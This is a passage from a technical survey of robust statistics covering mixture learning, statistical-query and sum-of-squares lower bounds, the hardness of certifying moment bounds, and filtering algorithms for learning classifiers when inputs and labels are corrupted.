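| Covariances | positive variance in every direction | may be flat in some directions |
| Guarantee | each component's parameters | the mixture as a whole; later also the parameters |

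No method can recover a component whose weight is below ε, since the adversary can delete it. The algorithm in the last column can ignore such a component because it hardly affects the mixture as a whole. When the adversary sees the data, that algorithm needs two independent corrupted samples, one to produce the candidates and one to choose among them.

### Clusters that are not Gaussian

A population has a mean whatever its distribution, but the components of a mixture depend on the assumed model. If one measurement is exactly zero for half of a cluster's members, those members have to be modelled as a separate cluster when components are assumed to be anti-concentrated. A strongly skewed cluster may likewise need several Gaussians. The analyst can increase the number of components k to improve the fit, but the required sample size grows as d^(O(k)) and the components no longer correspond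 to real groups.

Liu and Moitra note that Pearson, like many later users, meant the Gaussian mixture only as an approximation. As with a single Gaussian, if the true distribution is within total variation distance t of the model, the mismatch counts as extra contamination and the error bound becomes (ε+t)^(c_k). When c_k is small, a mismatch of a few per cent can make the bound useless.

Clustering by means depends much less on the exact shape of the clusters. It works for skewed or lumpy clusters if they are sub-Gaussian and far enough apart, and for heavy-tailed clusters if they are farther apart still. For clusters that differ in shape, Jia and Vempala's method also works for well-separated strongly log-concave components.

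For other shapes, some results show only that learning is possible with enough data. *Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations* (Boushehrian and Najafi, 2025) covers mixtures of uniform distributions on boxes as well as Gaussian mixtures, when an adversary may move s of the points by a bounded amount. The paper gives no efficient algorithm, and the required sample size grows with s², so the tolerated fraction of corrupted points shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

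Practical methods still mostly assume Gaussian components. *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting* (Zhang and Singer, 2026) fits mixtures of Gaussians that each vary in only a few directions, plus added noise, by iteratively matching the data's moments. Each iteration lowers the weights of points that pull the parameters strongly in a common direction. The method substantially outperformed non-robust moment matching in numerical experiments. Its guarantee applies only near the true parameters and for ε below one-third, the same threshold as for the reweighting methods for means.

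## What efficient algorithms cannot do under these assumptions

Several estimators in earlier sections fall short of what unlimited computing time would allow. On Gaussian data under strong contamination, the filter's error is larger than optimal by a factor of √log(1/ε). Sum-of-squares methods need a power of d that grows with the number of moments they use, and for Gaussian mixtures the power grows with the number of components. A single construction gives evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid these losses.

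### Data with one hidden direction

Let A be a distribution on the line whose first t moments equal those of a standard Gaussian, and let v be an unknown unit vector in d dimensions. Each data point has a coordinate along v drawn from A and is standard Gaussian in every perpendicular direction. Finding v is called non-Gaussian component analysis.

With unlimited time, a number of points proportional to d is enough for a fixed A. The analyst checks whether the data look like A when projected onto each direction in a fine grid, but the grid has exponentially many directions. A much faster method finds v from the (t+1)-th moments, the first that can differ from a Gaussian's, but it needs about d^((t+1)/2) points.

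*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) showed that statistical query (SQ) algorithms cannot do much better. An SQ algorithm chooses a bounded function and receives its average over the distribution, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. An average over n points is off by about 1/√n, so a tolerance of τ corresponds to roughly 1/τ² points. Eigenvector computations, moment methods and local search can all work this way.

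The proof compares two candidate directions, u and v. Let r_v(x) be the density of the data with hidden direction v, divided by the standard Gaussian density. Hermite polynomials h_j are polynomials of degree j that are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian. Because the first t moments match, the expansion of r_v in these polynomials has no terms of degree 1 to t:

r_v(x) − 1 = Σ_{j>t} a_j h_j(⟨x, v⟩).

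Under a Gaussian, the average of h_j(⟨X, u⟩)h_j(⟨X, v⟩) is ⟨u, v⟩^j, so

average of (r_u − 1)(r_v − 1) = Σ_{j>t} a_j² ⟨u, v⟩^j.

Two random directions have an inner product of about 1/√d, so this sum is of order d^(−(t+1)/2), or 10⁻⁸ when d = 10,000 and t = 3. The functions r_v − 1 for different directions are therefore almost uncorrelated, and no single query can correlate strongly with many of them. For nearly every v, the answer to a query differs from the pure Gaussian answer by at most about d^(−(t+1)/4), or 10⁻⁴ in this example. The algorithm must either request answers that precise, which takes about 10⁸ points, or make more than polynomially many queries.

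### Gaussian inliers under strong contamination

This applies to a robust estimation problem if the adversary can arrange the corrupted data to have this form, with the unknown mean along v. An accurate estimate of the mean then reveals v.

For example, let ε = 0.01 and let the inliers be Gaussian with identity covariance. The adversary deletes the top 1% of the inliers along v, which lie 2.67 above the inlier mean on average, and puts the same number of points 2.68 below it. The mean of the data drops by 0.053, but the variance along v stays within 0.3% of 1. If the inliers' mean is 0.053 along v, the corrupted data have mean zero and a covariance very close to the identity, so the filter removes nothing. The median along v would be off by only 0.025, but the analyst does not know v.

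These data still have a skewness of about −0.23 along v, so their third moments would reveal the direction. The adversary can remove this skewness by rearranging its points, but doing so reduces the shift. For any fixed number of matched moments, the shift remains a constant fraction of ε√log(1/ε). Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart conclude that the 2016 estimators have essentially the best accuracy that a polynomial-time SQ algorithm can reach. They also give a slower algorithm that filters on higher moments to achieve error of order ε, and its running time is close to their lower bound.

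### Sub-Gaussian inliers with unknown covariance

If the inliers are only sub-Gaussian, the adversary can place outliers farther away, because the inliers can have lower moments than a Gaussian and so offset what the outliers add. With ε = 0.001 and outliers 4.7 units out along v, the outliers add 0.0047 to the mean, 0.022 to the second moment, 0.11 to the third and 0.5 to the fourth. Some bounded distribution of inliers supplies exactly the rest, including a fourth moment of 2.5, so the combined data match the first four moments of a standard Gaussian.

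In general, outliers at a distance of about ε^(−1/t) can match t moments and shift the mean by about ε^(1−1/t). This explains the sample size of d^(Ω(t)), whose exponent grows in proportion to t, that Diakonikolas and colleagues cite for efficient algorithms with this error. The table shows how the numbers change with t when ε = 0.001, d = 10,000 and the outliers contribute 0.5 to the t-th moment. The last two columns omit constants.

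| Moments matched, t | Distance of outliers | Shift in the mean | Points for an ordinary sampling error this small: d/shift² | Points to find v efficiently: d^((t+1)/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 0.022 | 20 million | 1 million |
| 4 | 4.7 | 0.0047 | 450 million | 10 billion |
| 6 | 2.8 | 0.0028 | 1.3 billion | 100 trillion |

For t = 2, ordinary sampling error already requires more points than the computational lower bound does. This agrees with the filter, which reaches an error of order √ε with a sample size nearly proportional to d. For t = 4 and above, the computational lower bound requires more points than sampling error does.

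The construction fails if the analyst knows more about the inliers. If the analyst knows their covariance is the identity, the outliers raise the variance along v to about 1.02 at t = 4, and the filter can use that excess. If the inliers are Gaussian with unknown covariance, their fourth moment must be three times their squared variance, so it cannot drop to 2.5 while the variance stays near 1.

### Mixtures of thin slabs

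Mixtures can be hard to learn efficiently even without an adversary. Let A be a mixture of three very narrow Gaussians centred near −√3, 0 and √3, with weights 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. In the limit of zero width, A has variance 1, fourth moment 3 and odd moments zero, like a standard Gaussian, but its sixth moment is 9 instead of 15. If each component has standard deviation s, multiplying the centres by √(1−s²) makes the first five moments match the standard Gaussian's exactly.

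With suitable centres and weights, k narrow curves can match 2k−1 moments. In d dimensions, the data form k parallel slabs, each thin along v and wide in all other directions. Researchers call these "parallel pancakes". Finding v through the first moment that differs takes about d^k points, or a million for k = 3 and d = 100. The SQ bound also has the form d^(Ω(k)).

The slabs barely overlap, so the difficulty does not come from points that could belong to more than one component. According to Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, polynomially many points in d and k are enough to learn the components if computing time is unlimited. The polynomial-time algorithms for mixtures avoid the lower bound only by treating k as fixed.

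Cryptography also provides evidence that this problem is hard. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2024), in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, cite reductions showing that an efficient algorithm for such mixtures would solve learning with errors faster than cryptographers believe possible. Learning with errors is the problem of solving linear equations modulo an integer when small errors have been added to them. They note that no such reduction is known for the other applications, and that learning with errors may be the wrong problem to reduce from in those cases.

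### When outliers create the gap

For some problems, efficient algorithms use about as few points as possible on clean data but seem to need more once there are outliers. One example is estimating the covariance of a d-dimensional Gaussian to within 10% in every direction. On clean data, the sample covariance does this with order d points. With outliers, a slow robust estimator still needs only order d points, but Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart give evidence that efficient ones need about d². In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, that means 100 million points instead of 10,000.

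The same happens for a mean with only s non-zero coordinates. When some of the data are corrupted, the number of samples that efficient methods need rises from about s log d to about s² log d.

### Other kinds of algorithm

An SQ bound limits only SQ algorithms, but for problems like this one, low-degree tests are essentially as powerful as SQ algorithms. A low-degree test uses a low-degree polynomial of the whole dataset whose average on hidden-direction data is many standard deviations from its average on Gaussian data. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) extends the bounds to tests that accept or reject according to whether a polynomial exceeds a threshold.

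Neither class includes the semidefinite programs behind sum-of-squares estimators, but Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues proved that these fail too. If A matches t moments and meets some mild conditions, sum-of-squares programs cannot rule out a hidden direction in purely Gaussian data given fewer than d^((1−c)(t+1)/2) points, for any constant c > 0. The bound covers Gaussian means under total variation contamination, inliers with bounded moments, and mixtures of k Gaussians. It applies to programs of degree somewhat below √(log d/log log d), which exceeds any fixed degree once d is large enough. This expression is only about 2 at d = 10,000, so the theorem is asymptotic and does not show that a particular program fails at a realistic size.

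Some algorithms lie outside all these classes, and one of them solves problems that are hard for SQ algorithms. Suppose A takes only the values 1 and −1, each with probability one half. It matches three Gaussian moments, so the SQ bound calls for about d² points. A method based on lattice reduction needs only about d:

1. Take d+1 points x_i. In d dimensions they must satisfy some linear relation Σ c_i x_i = 0, and linear algebra finds the coefficients c_i.
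2. Taking the inner product with v gives Σ c_i z_i = 0, where each z_i = ⟨x_i, v⟩ is an unknown sign.
3. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm searches for small whole numbers z_i that satisfy this equation. If the coefficients have enough digits, only the true signs and multiples of them work.
4. Solve the equations ⟨x_i, v⟩ = z_i for v.

Similar methods work for other discrete A, no matter how many moments match. But they need exact values, and Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues point out that a little noise in A makes the methods fail completely. In the robust estimation problems above, A has a continuous density, and an adversary can always add noise to its own points. The slabs also have some thickness. Lattice reduction therefore does not undermine these applications, but it is a reason to treat SQ bounds as strong evidence of hardness rather than proof.

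### The hardness of checking a moment bound

So far, the data have been random draws. Robust estimators also need certificates for moment bounds. For an arbitrary list of points, even deciding whether the fourth moment is small in every direction appears hard. The fourth root of the largest fourth moment over all directions is, up to scaling, the 2-to-4 norm of the matrix whose rows are the points.

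The evidence comes from a graph problem. The expansion of a set of vertices is the probability that a random step from a random vertex in the set leaves the set. Under the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, as stated in the University of Washington's *Some open problems in robust statistics (and friends)* (2025), for every η > 0 there is a δ > 0 for which it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs where some set containing a small share δ of the vertices has expansion at most η from graphs where every set of that size has expansion at least 1−η.

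A 2012 reduction by Barak and colleagues turns such a graph into a list of points, one per vertex. Each point's coordinates are the vertex's entries in the random-walk matrix's eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Projecting the points onto a direction gives one number per vertex, and neighbouring vertices tend to have similar numbers. If a set containing a fraction δ of the vertices hardly expands, some direction gives values near 1/√δ on the set and near zero elsewhere. The second moment in that direction is about 1, but the fourth is about 1/δ, which is 10,000 when δ = 0.0001. If all small sets expand well, the fourth moment is bounded in every direction. A constant-factor test for fourth moments would therefore distinguish the two kinds of graph.

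Hopkins and Li adapted the reduction so that, when all small sets expand, the distribution's moments up to any chosen fixed order have sub-Gaussian bounds. If every distribution with such bounds had a constant-factor certificate for its fourth moment, a semidefinite program could find these certificates and so solve a problem that is NP-hard under the small-set expansion hypothesis. So if the hypothesis holds and P ≠ NP, some of these distributions have no such certificate.

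Yet every sub-Gaussian distribution has one. The two results are compatible because a short list of points cannot have sub-Gaussian moments of every order. For example, if a million points in 100 dimensions have identity covariance, their average squared distance from the mean is 100, so at least one point is 10 or more units from the mean. In the direction of that point, the m-th moment is at least 10^m/10⁶. For m = 8 this bound is 100, just below the Gaussian value of 105, but for m = 10 it is 10,000, compared with 945 for a Gaussian.

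A list of points can satisfy the bound at every order only if its length is exponential in d. An algorithm can then try a fine grid of directions in time polynomial in the length of the list, so the problem is no longer hard. A small sample from a sub-Gaussian distribution also violates the bound at high orders, but a certificate for the distribution also gives one for the sample. The hard lists have the right moments up to a fixed order but are not typical samples of any sub-Gaussian distribution.

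Hardness of certification also does not prove that estimation is hard, since an estimator might work without certificates. According to the University of Washington notes, it is open whether any standard worst-case assumption rules out efficient estimation of the mean with error well below √ε when the inliers have bounded k-th moments for a fixed k ≥ 4. Hopkins and Li derived such a hardness result only from a strengthened form of the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis.

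### Two hypotheses that changed status in October 2026

Each bound for hidden directions limits a specific class of algorithms, so it doesn't rely on an unproved hypothesis. Bounds on certification that apply to every algorithm do rely on one, and the hypothesis behind an older bound on the 2-to-4 norm turned out to be false.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that solving 3SAT with N variables takes time at least 2^(cN) for some constant c > 0. 3SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. According to Hopkins and Tiegel, Barak and colleagues derived from this hypothesis that, for a matrix with n rows and any a < 1/2, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the 2-to-4 norm within a factor 2^((log n)^a).

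In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis with separate algorithms. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2 to a power of order N log log N/√log N, which grows more slowly than 2^(cN) for every c > 0. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) also cites an elementary refutation that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published in November.

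The new algorithms make no practical difference. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Majdoddin (2026) improved the analysis of Anthropic's algorithm in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, but still estimated that, for general 3SAT, it overtakes the best earlier methods only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

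Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which they show is equivalent to the claim that 3SAT cannot be solved in time 2^(N^(1−c)) for any constant c > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this hypothesis, and many older lower bounds still hold with slightly smaller exponents.

The bound on the 2-to-4 norm appears to be one of them. Its reduction turns a formula with N variables into a matrix with about 2^√N rows, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so log n is about √N. Under the weaker hypothesis, a constant-factor approximation would then take about 2^((log n)^(2−2c)) time for every c > 0, which is still more than polynomial in n. The range of a stays the same because its inequality was strict and leaves room for this loss.

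Karthik and Minzer (2026) make the same substitution for clustering in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means*. They use the weaker hypothesis, under another name, in place of a recent hypothesis about expander graphs, which they show is false in the range that an earlier proof needed.

The other change was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and the value of either determines the value the other must take. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies nearly all constraints from games in which every assignment satisfies very few. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) reports that the computer-checked version of the proof covers the full statement. The theorem implies that for many optimisation problems it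 is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard semidefinite program (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

This does not settle the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, which implies the Unique Games Conjecture but is not known to follow from it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the theoretical computer science results released that day, lists no proof or refutation of the hypothesis. In November 2026, *Flows in High Degree Places* (Hershkowitz and Huang, 2026) still assumed it, calling it "a standard complexity assumption", and *Two (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction* (2026) also relied on it. The result that sub-Gaussian bounds on a fixed number of moments do not guarantee a certificate therefore remains conditional on the hypothesis.

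For fourth moments alone, sum-of-squares methods have an unconditional limit. Hopkins and Tiegel cite a theorem of Harrow, Natarajan and Wu showing that these methods need degree at least order log d, up to factors of log log d, to approximate the 2-to-4 norm within any constant factor. The size of the program grows as d to a power proportional to its degree, so the running time is superpolynomial.

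Hopkins and Tiegel deduce from this that a factor of d^(1/p) requires degree about p, up to logarithmic factors in p. An approximation within d^0.01 would need degree roughly 100. An algorithm of that degree is impractical but still runs in polynomial time, and nobody knows whether polynomial-time algorithms can achieve a factor of d^c for every constant c > 0.

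## Training classifiers when both inputs and labels are corrupted

A classifier assigns one of two labels, 1 or −1, to each input x. Suppose the clean examples are pairs (x, f(x)), where the inputs follow a distribution D in d dimensions and the target function f belongs to a known class. The simplest class is the halfspaces, which assign opposite labels to the two sides of a hyperplane. Under strong contamination, the adversary chooses both the inputs and the labels of the examples it inserts. The learner outputs a classifier h, whose error is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) for a new x drawn from D.

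Agnostic learning is a more widely studied problem in which the adversary can change only the labels, so the inputs still follow D. Papers on it usually measure error against the noisy labels and aim for an error of at most opt + γ, where opt is the lowest such error of any function in the class.

With unlimited computing time, a learner can handle strong contamination without any assumption about D. It picks the function in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the corrupted sample, where an outlier counts as only one mistake however far away it lies. The target f makes at most εn mistakes on this sample, so the chosen function does too. On the clean sample, the chosen function may also misclassify the εn examples that the adversary removed. Its error is therefore at most 2ε + γ, if the class is simple enough for a sample of moderate size to represent D.

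Finding that function is the hard part. *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014) notes that when the inputs are arbitrary and the labels noisy, finding a nearly optimal halfspace is NP-hard. A learner allowed to output any kind of classifier would still have to solve the long-standing open problem of learning DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs) from clean data. So in this problem, assumptions about the inputs mainly make learning faster rather than more accurate.

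### Polynomial regression

The standard method for noisy labels, due to Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio, has two steps:

1. Find the polynomial p of degree at most ℓ with the smallest average of |y − p(x)| over the examples, where y is the label.
2. Choose the threshold t for which the sign of p(x) − t makes the fewest mistakes, and output that classifier.

Fitting a polynomial and thresholding it works for any class whose functions are close to low-degree polynomials under D. Suppose some polynomial p* differs from f by at most γ on average. Flipping a label changes |y − p*(x)| by at most 2, so the average loss of p* on the noisy data is at most 2ε + γ, and the fitted polynomial p does at least as well. A threshold t drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] misclassifies a given example with probability at most |y − p(x)|/2. The best t does no worse than a random one, so the classifier gets at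 most ε + γ/2 of the noisy labels wrong.

A polynomial of degree ℓ in d dimensions has on the order of d^ℓ coefficients. For degree 4 in 100 dimensions, there are 4.6 million. The running time is polynomial in d^ℓ/γ, and *Moment-Matching Polynomials* (2013) mentions that a standard support vector machine with a polynomial kernel can fit the polynomial. For halfspaces and Gaussian inputs, a degree of order 1/γ² is enough. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) extends this, up to a logarithmic factor, to every class whose boundaries have bounded Gaussian surface area, a measure of how much probability mass lies close to the boundary.

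One corrupted input can make the method fail, because every non-constant polynomial becomes huge far enough from the origin. For example, let f(x) be the sign of a single Gaussian variable. The cubic with the smallest squared error is about 1.20x − 0.133x³, and its average loss on clean data is at most 0.51. At x = 100 it equals about −133,000. If the adversary puts one of 10,000 examples there with the label 1, the cubic's average loss rises by about 13. The zero polynomial has an average loss of 1, so the regression does not select the good cubic.

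As with mean estimation, discarding unusually long inputs is not enough. In 100 dimensions, where a typical input has length 10, the adversary can place 1% of the inputs at that length in the direction perpendicular to the halfspace's boundary. The same cubic is about −121 there, which adds 1.2 to the average loss.

### Iterative polynomial filtering

Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, remove the dangerous inputs before running the regression. Their filter plays the same role as the spectral filter for mean estimation, but examines polynomials instead of variances. It also needs a reference sample of clean, unlabeled inputs from D.

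The learner does not know p*, the polynomial close to f, but it knows one property of it. Because f is always 1 or −1, p*² must usually be close to 1. The difference p*² − 1 equals (p* − f)(p* + f), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average absolute value is small whenever the average of (p* − f)² is. The filter therefore controls every polynomial that is small on average under D, and p*² − 1 is one of them:

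1. Consider all polynomials of degree at most 2ℓ whose average absolute value on the reference sample is below a small tolerance and whose mean square there is below a fixed limit.
2. Remove every input at which one of these polynomials exceeds a large bound B.
3. Find the polynomial q in this family with the largest average on the remaining data. If that average is small, stop.
4. Otherwise, find a cut-off that |q| exceeds on more than twice as large a share of the data as of the reference sample. Remove the inputs beyond it and return to step 3.

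Steps 2 and 3 are convex optimisation problems, so they take time polynomial in d^ℓ and the sample sizes.

A suitable cut-off always exists, as with the spectral filter. If none did, the average of |q| on the data would be at most about twice its average on the reference sample, which is too small to trigger step 4.

The cut-off rule also limits how many inliers step 4 removes. If |q| exceeds the cut-off on 1% of the reference sample but 3% of the data, only about a third of the removed points can be inliers. Over all rounds, step 4 removes at least as many outliers as inliers.

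Hypercontractivity limits the number of inliers that step 2 removes. The version needed here bounds a polynomial's higher moments in terms of its average absolute value, and it holds for Gaussians, log-concave distributions and independent coin flips. It ensures that each polynomial's mean square on a large enough reference sample is within a factor of two of its mean square under D. A linear transformation turns the N monomials into N uncorrelated polynomials, each with mean square 1. For a clean input, their squares sum to N on average, so the sum is far above N for only a few inliers. At all other inliers, every polynomial in the family is below B.

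Hypercontractivity also ensures that p*² − 1 belongs to the family by bounding its mean square in terms of its average absolute value. This bound fails when features are rare, as it did in regression. For example, a polynomial that equals 100 on 0.01% of the inputs and zero elsewhere has an average absolute value of 0.01 but a mean square of 1.

### Where the 2ε comes from

After filtering, the learner runs polynomial regression on the remaining examples. Suppose a fraction a of the sample consists of outliers that survive the filter, and a fraction b of outliers that it removes, so a + b is at most ε. The classifier can then make mistakes on three groups of examples:

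- *Retained examples.* The bound on p*² − 1 means that |p*| is about 1 on a typical surviving outlier. Each such outlier therefore adds at most about 2 to the total loss of p*, or one mistake after halving. This allows about an mistakes.
- *Inliers that the filter removed.* There are at most about bn.
- *Inliers that the adversary replaced.* There are at most εn.

The total is at most 2ε, plus terms that sum to less than γ. For example, at ε = 0.05, the filter might remove outliers making up 3% of the sample and miss another 2%. The bound is then 2% + 3% + 5% = 10%, plus those terms.

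No learner can guarantee error below 2ε if its classifier must always give the same label to the same input. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) describes the standard argument. Suppose two functions in the class differ only on one input x*, which has probability 2ε. The adversary flips half of the labels at x*, so the data look the same whichever function is the target. The classifier must give x* one label, and if that label is wrong, its error is 2ε.

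But a classifier that flips a coin at x* has error ε in either case. Blanc proves that randomised classifiers can achieve error 3ε/2 with no information about D, and ε when D is known or can be sampled, and that both are optimal. Knowing the input distribution therefore does improve accuracy when the classifier may be random, although Blanc's method for reaching ε was too slow to run.

Within months, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, efficiently achieved error ε + γ, again for hypercontractive inputs and functions close to low-degree polynomials. For each candidate function c, Blanc's framework estimates how much of the data the adversary must have changed if c is the target. The estimate counts labels that contradict c and regions with more inputs than expected from the reference sample. For the true target, the estimate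 is at most about ε. So if a classifier disagrees with each c at a rate no higher than c's estimate, its error is about ε.

The efficient algorithm builds such a classifier over many rounds. Each round filters the data again, uses the sign of the current polynomial as a classifier, and adjusts the polynomial by gradient ascent. For each prediction, the final classifier uses the classifier from a randomly chosen round. By a standard guarantee for gradient ascent, the average over rounds nearly meets the requirement for all candidates simultaneously, including the unknown f.

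The randomness is often unnecessary. If no single input has much probability, the learner can divide the input space into many small regions and assign each a fixed round. The mistakes average out over the regions. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues show that this keeps the error at ε + γ for Gaussian inputs, for log-concave inputs with identity covariance, and for vectors of coin flips in high enough dimension. The factor 2 therefore comes from inputs that recur often, and a practical system could memorise their labels.

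### Running times

The table gives the running time for four classes. The inputs are Gaussian in the first two rows and independent coin flips in the last two. Õ hides logarithmic factors. A monotone function never changes from 1 to −1 when an input bit changes from −1 to 1. The circuits have s gates (AND, OR and NOT) in t layers.

| Class | Error 2ε + γ (2025) | Error ε + γ (2026) | Lower bound for noisy labels alone |
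|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces | d^Õ(log k/γ⁸) | d^Õ(log k/γ²) | d^Ω(√(log k)/γ) |
| Signs of degree-k polynomials | d^Õ(k²/γ⁸) | d^Õ(k²/γ²) | d^Ω(k²/γ²) |
| Monotone functions | d^Õ(√d/γ⁸) | d^Õ(√d/γ) | 2^Ω(√d/γ) |
| Circuits | d^(O(log s)^(t−1) · log(1/γ)) | the same | d^((log d)^Ω(t)) for s = d |

Some of the lower bounds hold only for statistical query algorithms or under cryptographic assumptions. They also concern learners that aim for error opt + γ on noisy labels, so they do not apply directly to learners judged against f. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues point out that their algorithm also works when the clean labels are themselves noisy, with opt added to the error. That harder problem includes agnostic learning, so the lower bounds apply to it.

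The table shows that corrupting the inputs as well as the labels adds little to the known running times, although before 2025 researchers widely believed that being close to a low-degree polynomial helped only against noisy labels. The filter needs a small average squared difference between p* and f, while agnostic learning needs only a small average absolute difference. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues proved that the weaker condition is enough for Gaussian and coin-flip inputs, although the degree rises from ℓ to order ℓ²/γ⁴. The proof for coin-flip inputs uses a 2026 result by OpenAI on signs of polynomials.

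These algorithms run in polynomial time only when γ is fixed. At γ = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the exponent 1/γ⁸ is 100 million and the exponent 1/γ² is 100. Even the smaller exponent means about 10^200 steps in 100 dimensions.

Faster algorithms have weaker guarantees. A 2018 method by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart learns intersections of k halfspaces in time polynomial in d for fixed k and γ, with an exponent that does not grow as γ shrinks. But its error is of order k^(4/11)·ε^(1/11), up to logarithms. For two halfspaces and ε = 0.01, this expression is about 0.85, which is worse than random guessing. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) improved the error to 4ε + γ, but with a running time exponential in a power of k. For a single halfspace and inputs drawn uniformly from the hypercube, *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly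 Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/γ, and its error is some fixed power of ε, plus γ.

### When the adversary adds most of the data

Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues also study heavy contamination, in which the adversary removes no clean examples but may add more examples than the clean set contains. The final dataset is at most Q times as large as the clean set, so when Q = 3, up to two-thirds of the data can be outliers.

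When outliers are a majority, a mean estimator has to return a list of candidates. Here the learner returns a single classifier, but its guarantee depends on how well the class fits the whole dataset. Let opt_total be the smallest fraction of all the examples, clean and added, that a function in the class can get wrong. The error is at most Q · opt_total + γ. With 10,000 clean examples and 20,000 added ones, Q is 3. If the best function gets 600 of the 30,000 wrong, opt_total is 2% and the bound is 6% + γ, since all 600 mistakes might fall on clean examples.

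The bound is useless if no function in the class fits the clean and added data well together. For example, an adversary can add a copy of the clean data with every label reversed, which leaves no information about the true labels and makes Q · opt_total equal to 1. More generally, if the class contains a function and its opposite, no learner can guarantee an error below half of Q · opt_total.

The earlier argument fails here because it allows about one mistake for every surviving outlier, so its error bound exceeds 100% when outliers outnumber inliers. The learner now needs a polynomial that is also close to f on the outliers. But the filter controls only averages of polynomials, and |f − p*| is not a polynomial.

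A learner can handle corrupted inputs and labels if each classifier f in the class has sandwiching polynomials under the input distribution D. These are two low-degree polynomials, one never above f and the other never below it, whose average difference under D is small. That difference is itself a polynomial, so a filter that removes outliers can keep its average small on the retained data. Since f lies between the two polynomials, both are close to f on the retained data, including any surviving outliers. Polynomial regression on this data therefore makes only slightly more mistakes than the best classifier in the class.

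The filter must also be more selective. It removes points only if at most about one in 2Q/γ of them is an inlier (one in 60 for Q = 3 and γ = 0.1). At that rate, even removing as many points as the dataset contains would discard only about 5% of the inliers.

The required degree increases with Q. For intersections of k halfspaces, the running time is d^Õ(Q²k⁶/γ⁴). For signs of degree-k polynomials with Gaussian inputs, the exponent contains Q/γ² raised to the power 4k·7^k, which is 392 for k = 2. Sandwiching is a much stronger requirement than closeness on average. The first version of the 2026 algorithm for ordinary strong contamination also needed sandwiching, but GPT-6 Astra later completed a proof that avoids it.

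Monotone functions show that closeness on average is not enough under heavy contamination. Let the inputs be d coin flips, and let f be constant, either 1 or −1. For each clean example, the adversary draws a new input and gives it the opposite label. Monotonicity restricts the labels of two inputs only if one is at least as large as the other in every coordinate. Two random inputs satisfy this with probability at most 2·(3/4)^d. With fewer than about 2^(d/10)/10 clean examples, the dataset most likely contains no such pair, so some monotone function fits every label and opt_total is zero.

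The learner should then have error at most γ, but it can only guess, because the data look the same whether f is always 1 or always −1. In 200 dimensions, 100,000 clean examples are too few, and the number needed grows exponentially with d. Under ordinary strong contamination, the exponent grows only as √d, up to logarithmic factors. The construction relies on false labels, and it is not known whether learning becomes easier if the adversary must label its added inputs correctly.

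### The need for trusted inputs

The robust estimators for means and regression only needed the inliers to satisfy a moment condition, but for the classifiers here, the learner must know D itself or be able to draw an uncorrupted reference sample from it. Knowing that the clean inputs are hypercontractive is not enough, because hypercontractivity determines a polynomial's mean square only up to a constant factor, while the proof of the 2ε bound requires the average of p*² to be almost exactly 1.

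A reference sample needs no labels, so it may be easy to obtain, for example if a company has many unlabelled records from a source that attackers cannot reach. But the efficient algorithms need a large sample. The 2025 bound on its size is (Ad)^(4ℓ)/γ⁶, up to constants and logarithms, where A is the hypercontractivity constant, d is the dimension and ℓ is the degree. With A = 1, d = 100 and γ = 0.1, this is 10¹⁴ inputs for degree 1. Blanc's slow method would need only about a million for halfspaces, along with about 10,000 labelled examples.

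Any mismatch between the reference distribution D and the distribution of the clean training inputs counts as contamination. If the two are within total variation distance t, the 2025 guarantee becomes 2(ε + t) + γ for inputs from D, and at most t more for inputs from the training distribution. With ε = 0.01 and t = 0.02, the bound for the training distribution rises from 2% + γ to 8% + γ. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm could work for a broad class of input distributions without a reference sample, as some algorithms for noisy labels do.

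## Testing the assumption, and test inputs that violate it

An analyst who doesn't know the input distribution D and has no trusted reference sample may assume that the inputs are roughly Gaussian. If the assumption is wrong, the learner still returns a classifier, but the error guarantee no longer applies.

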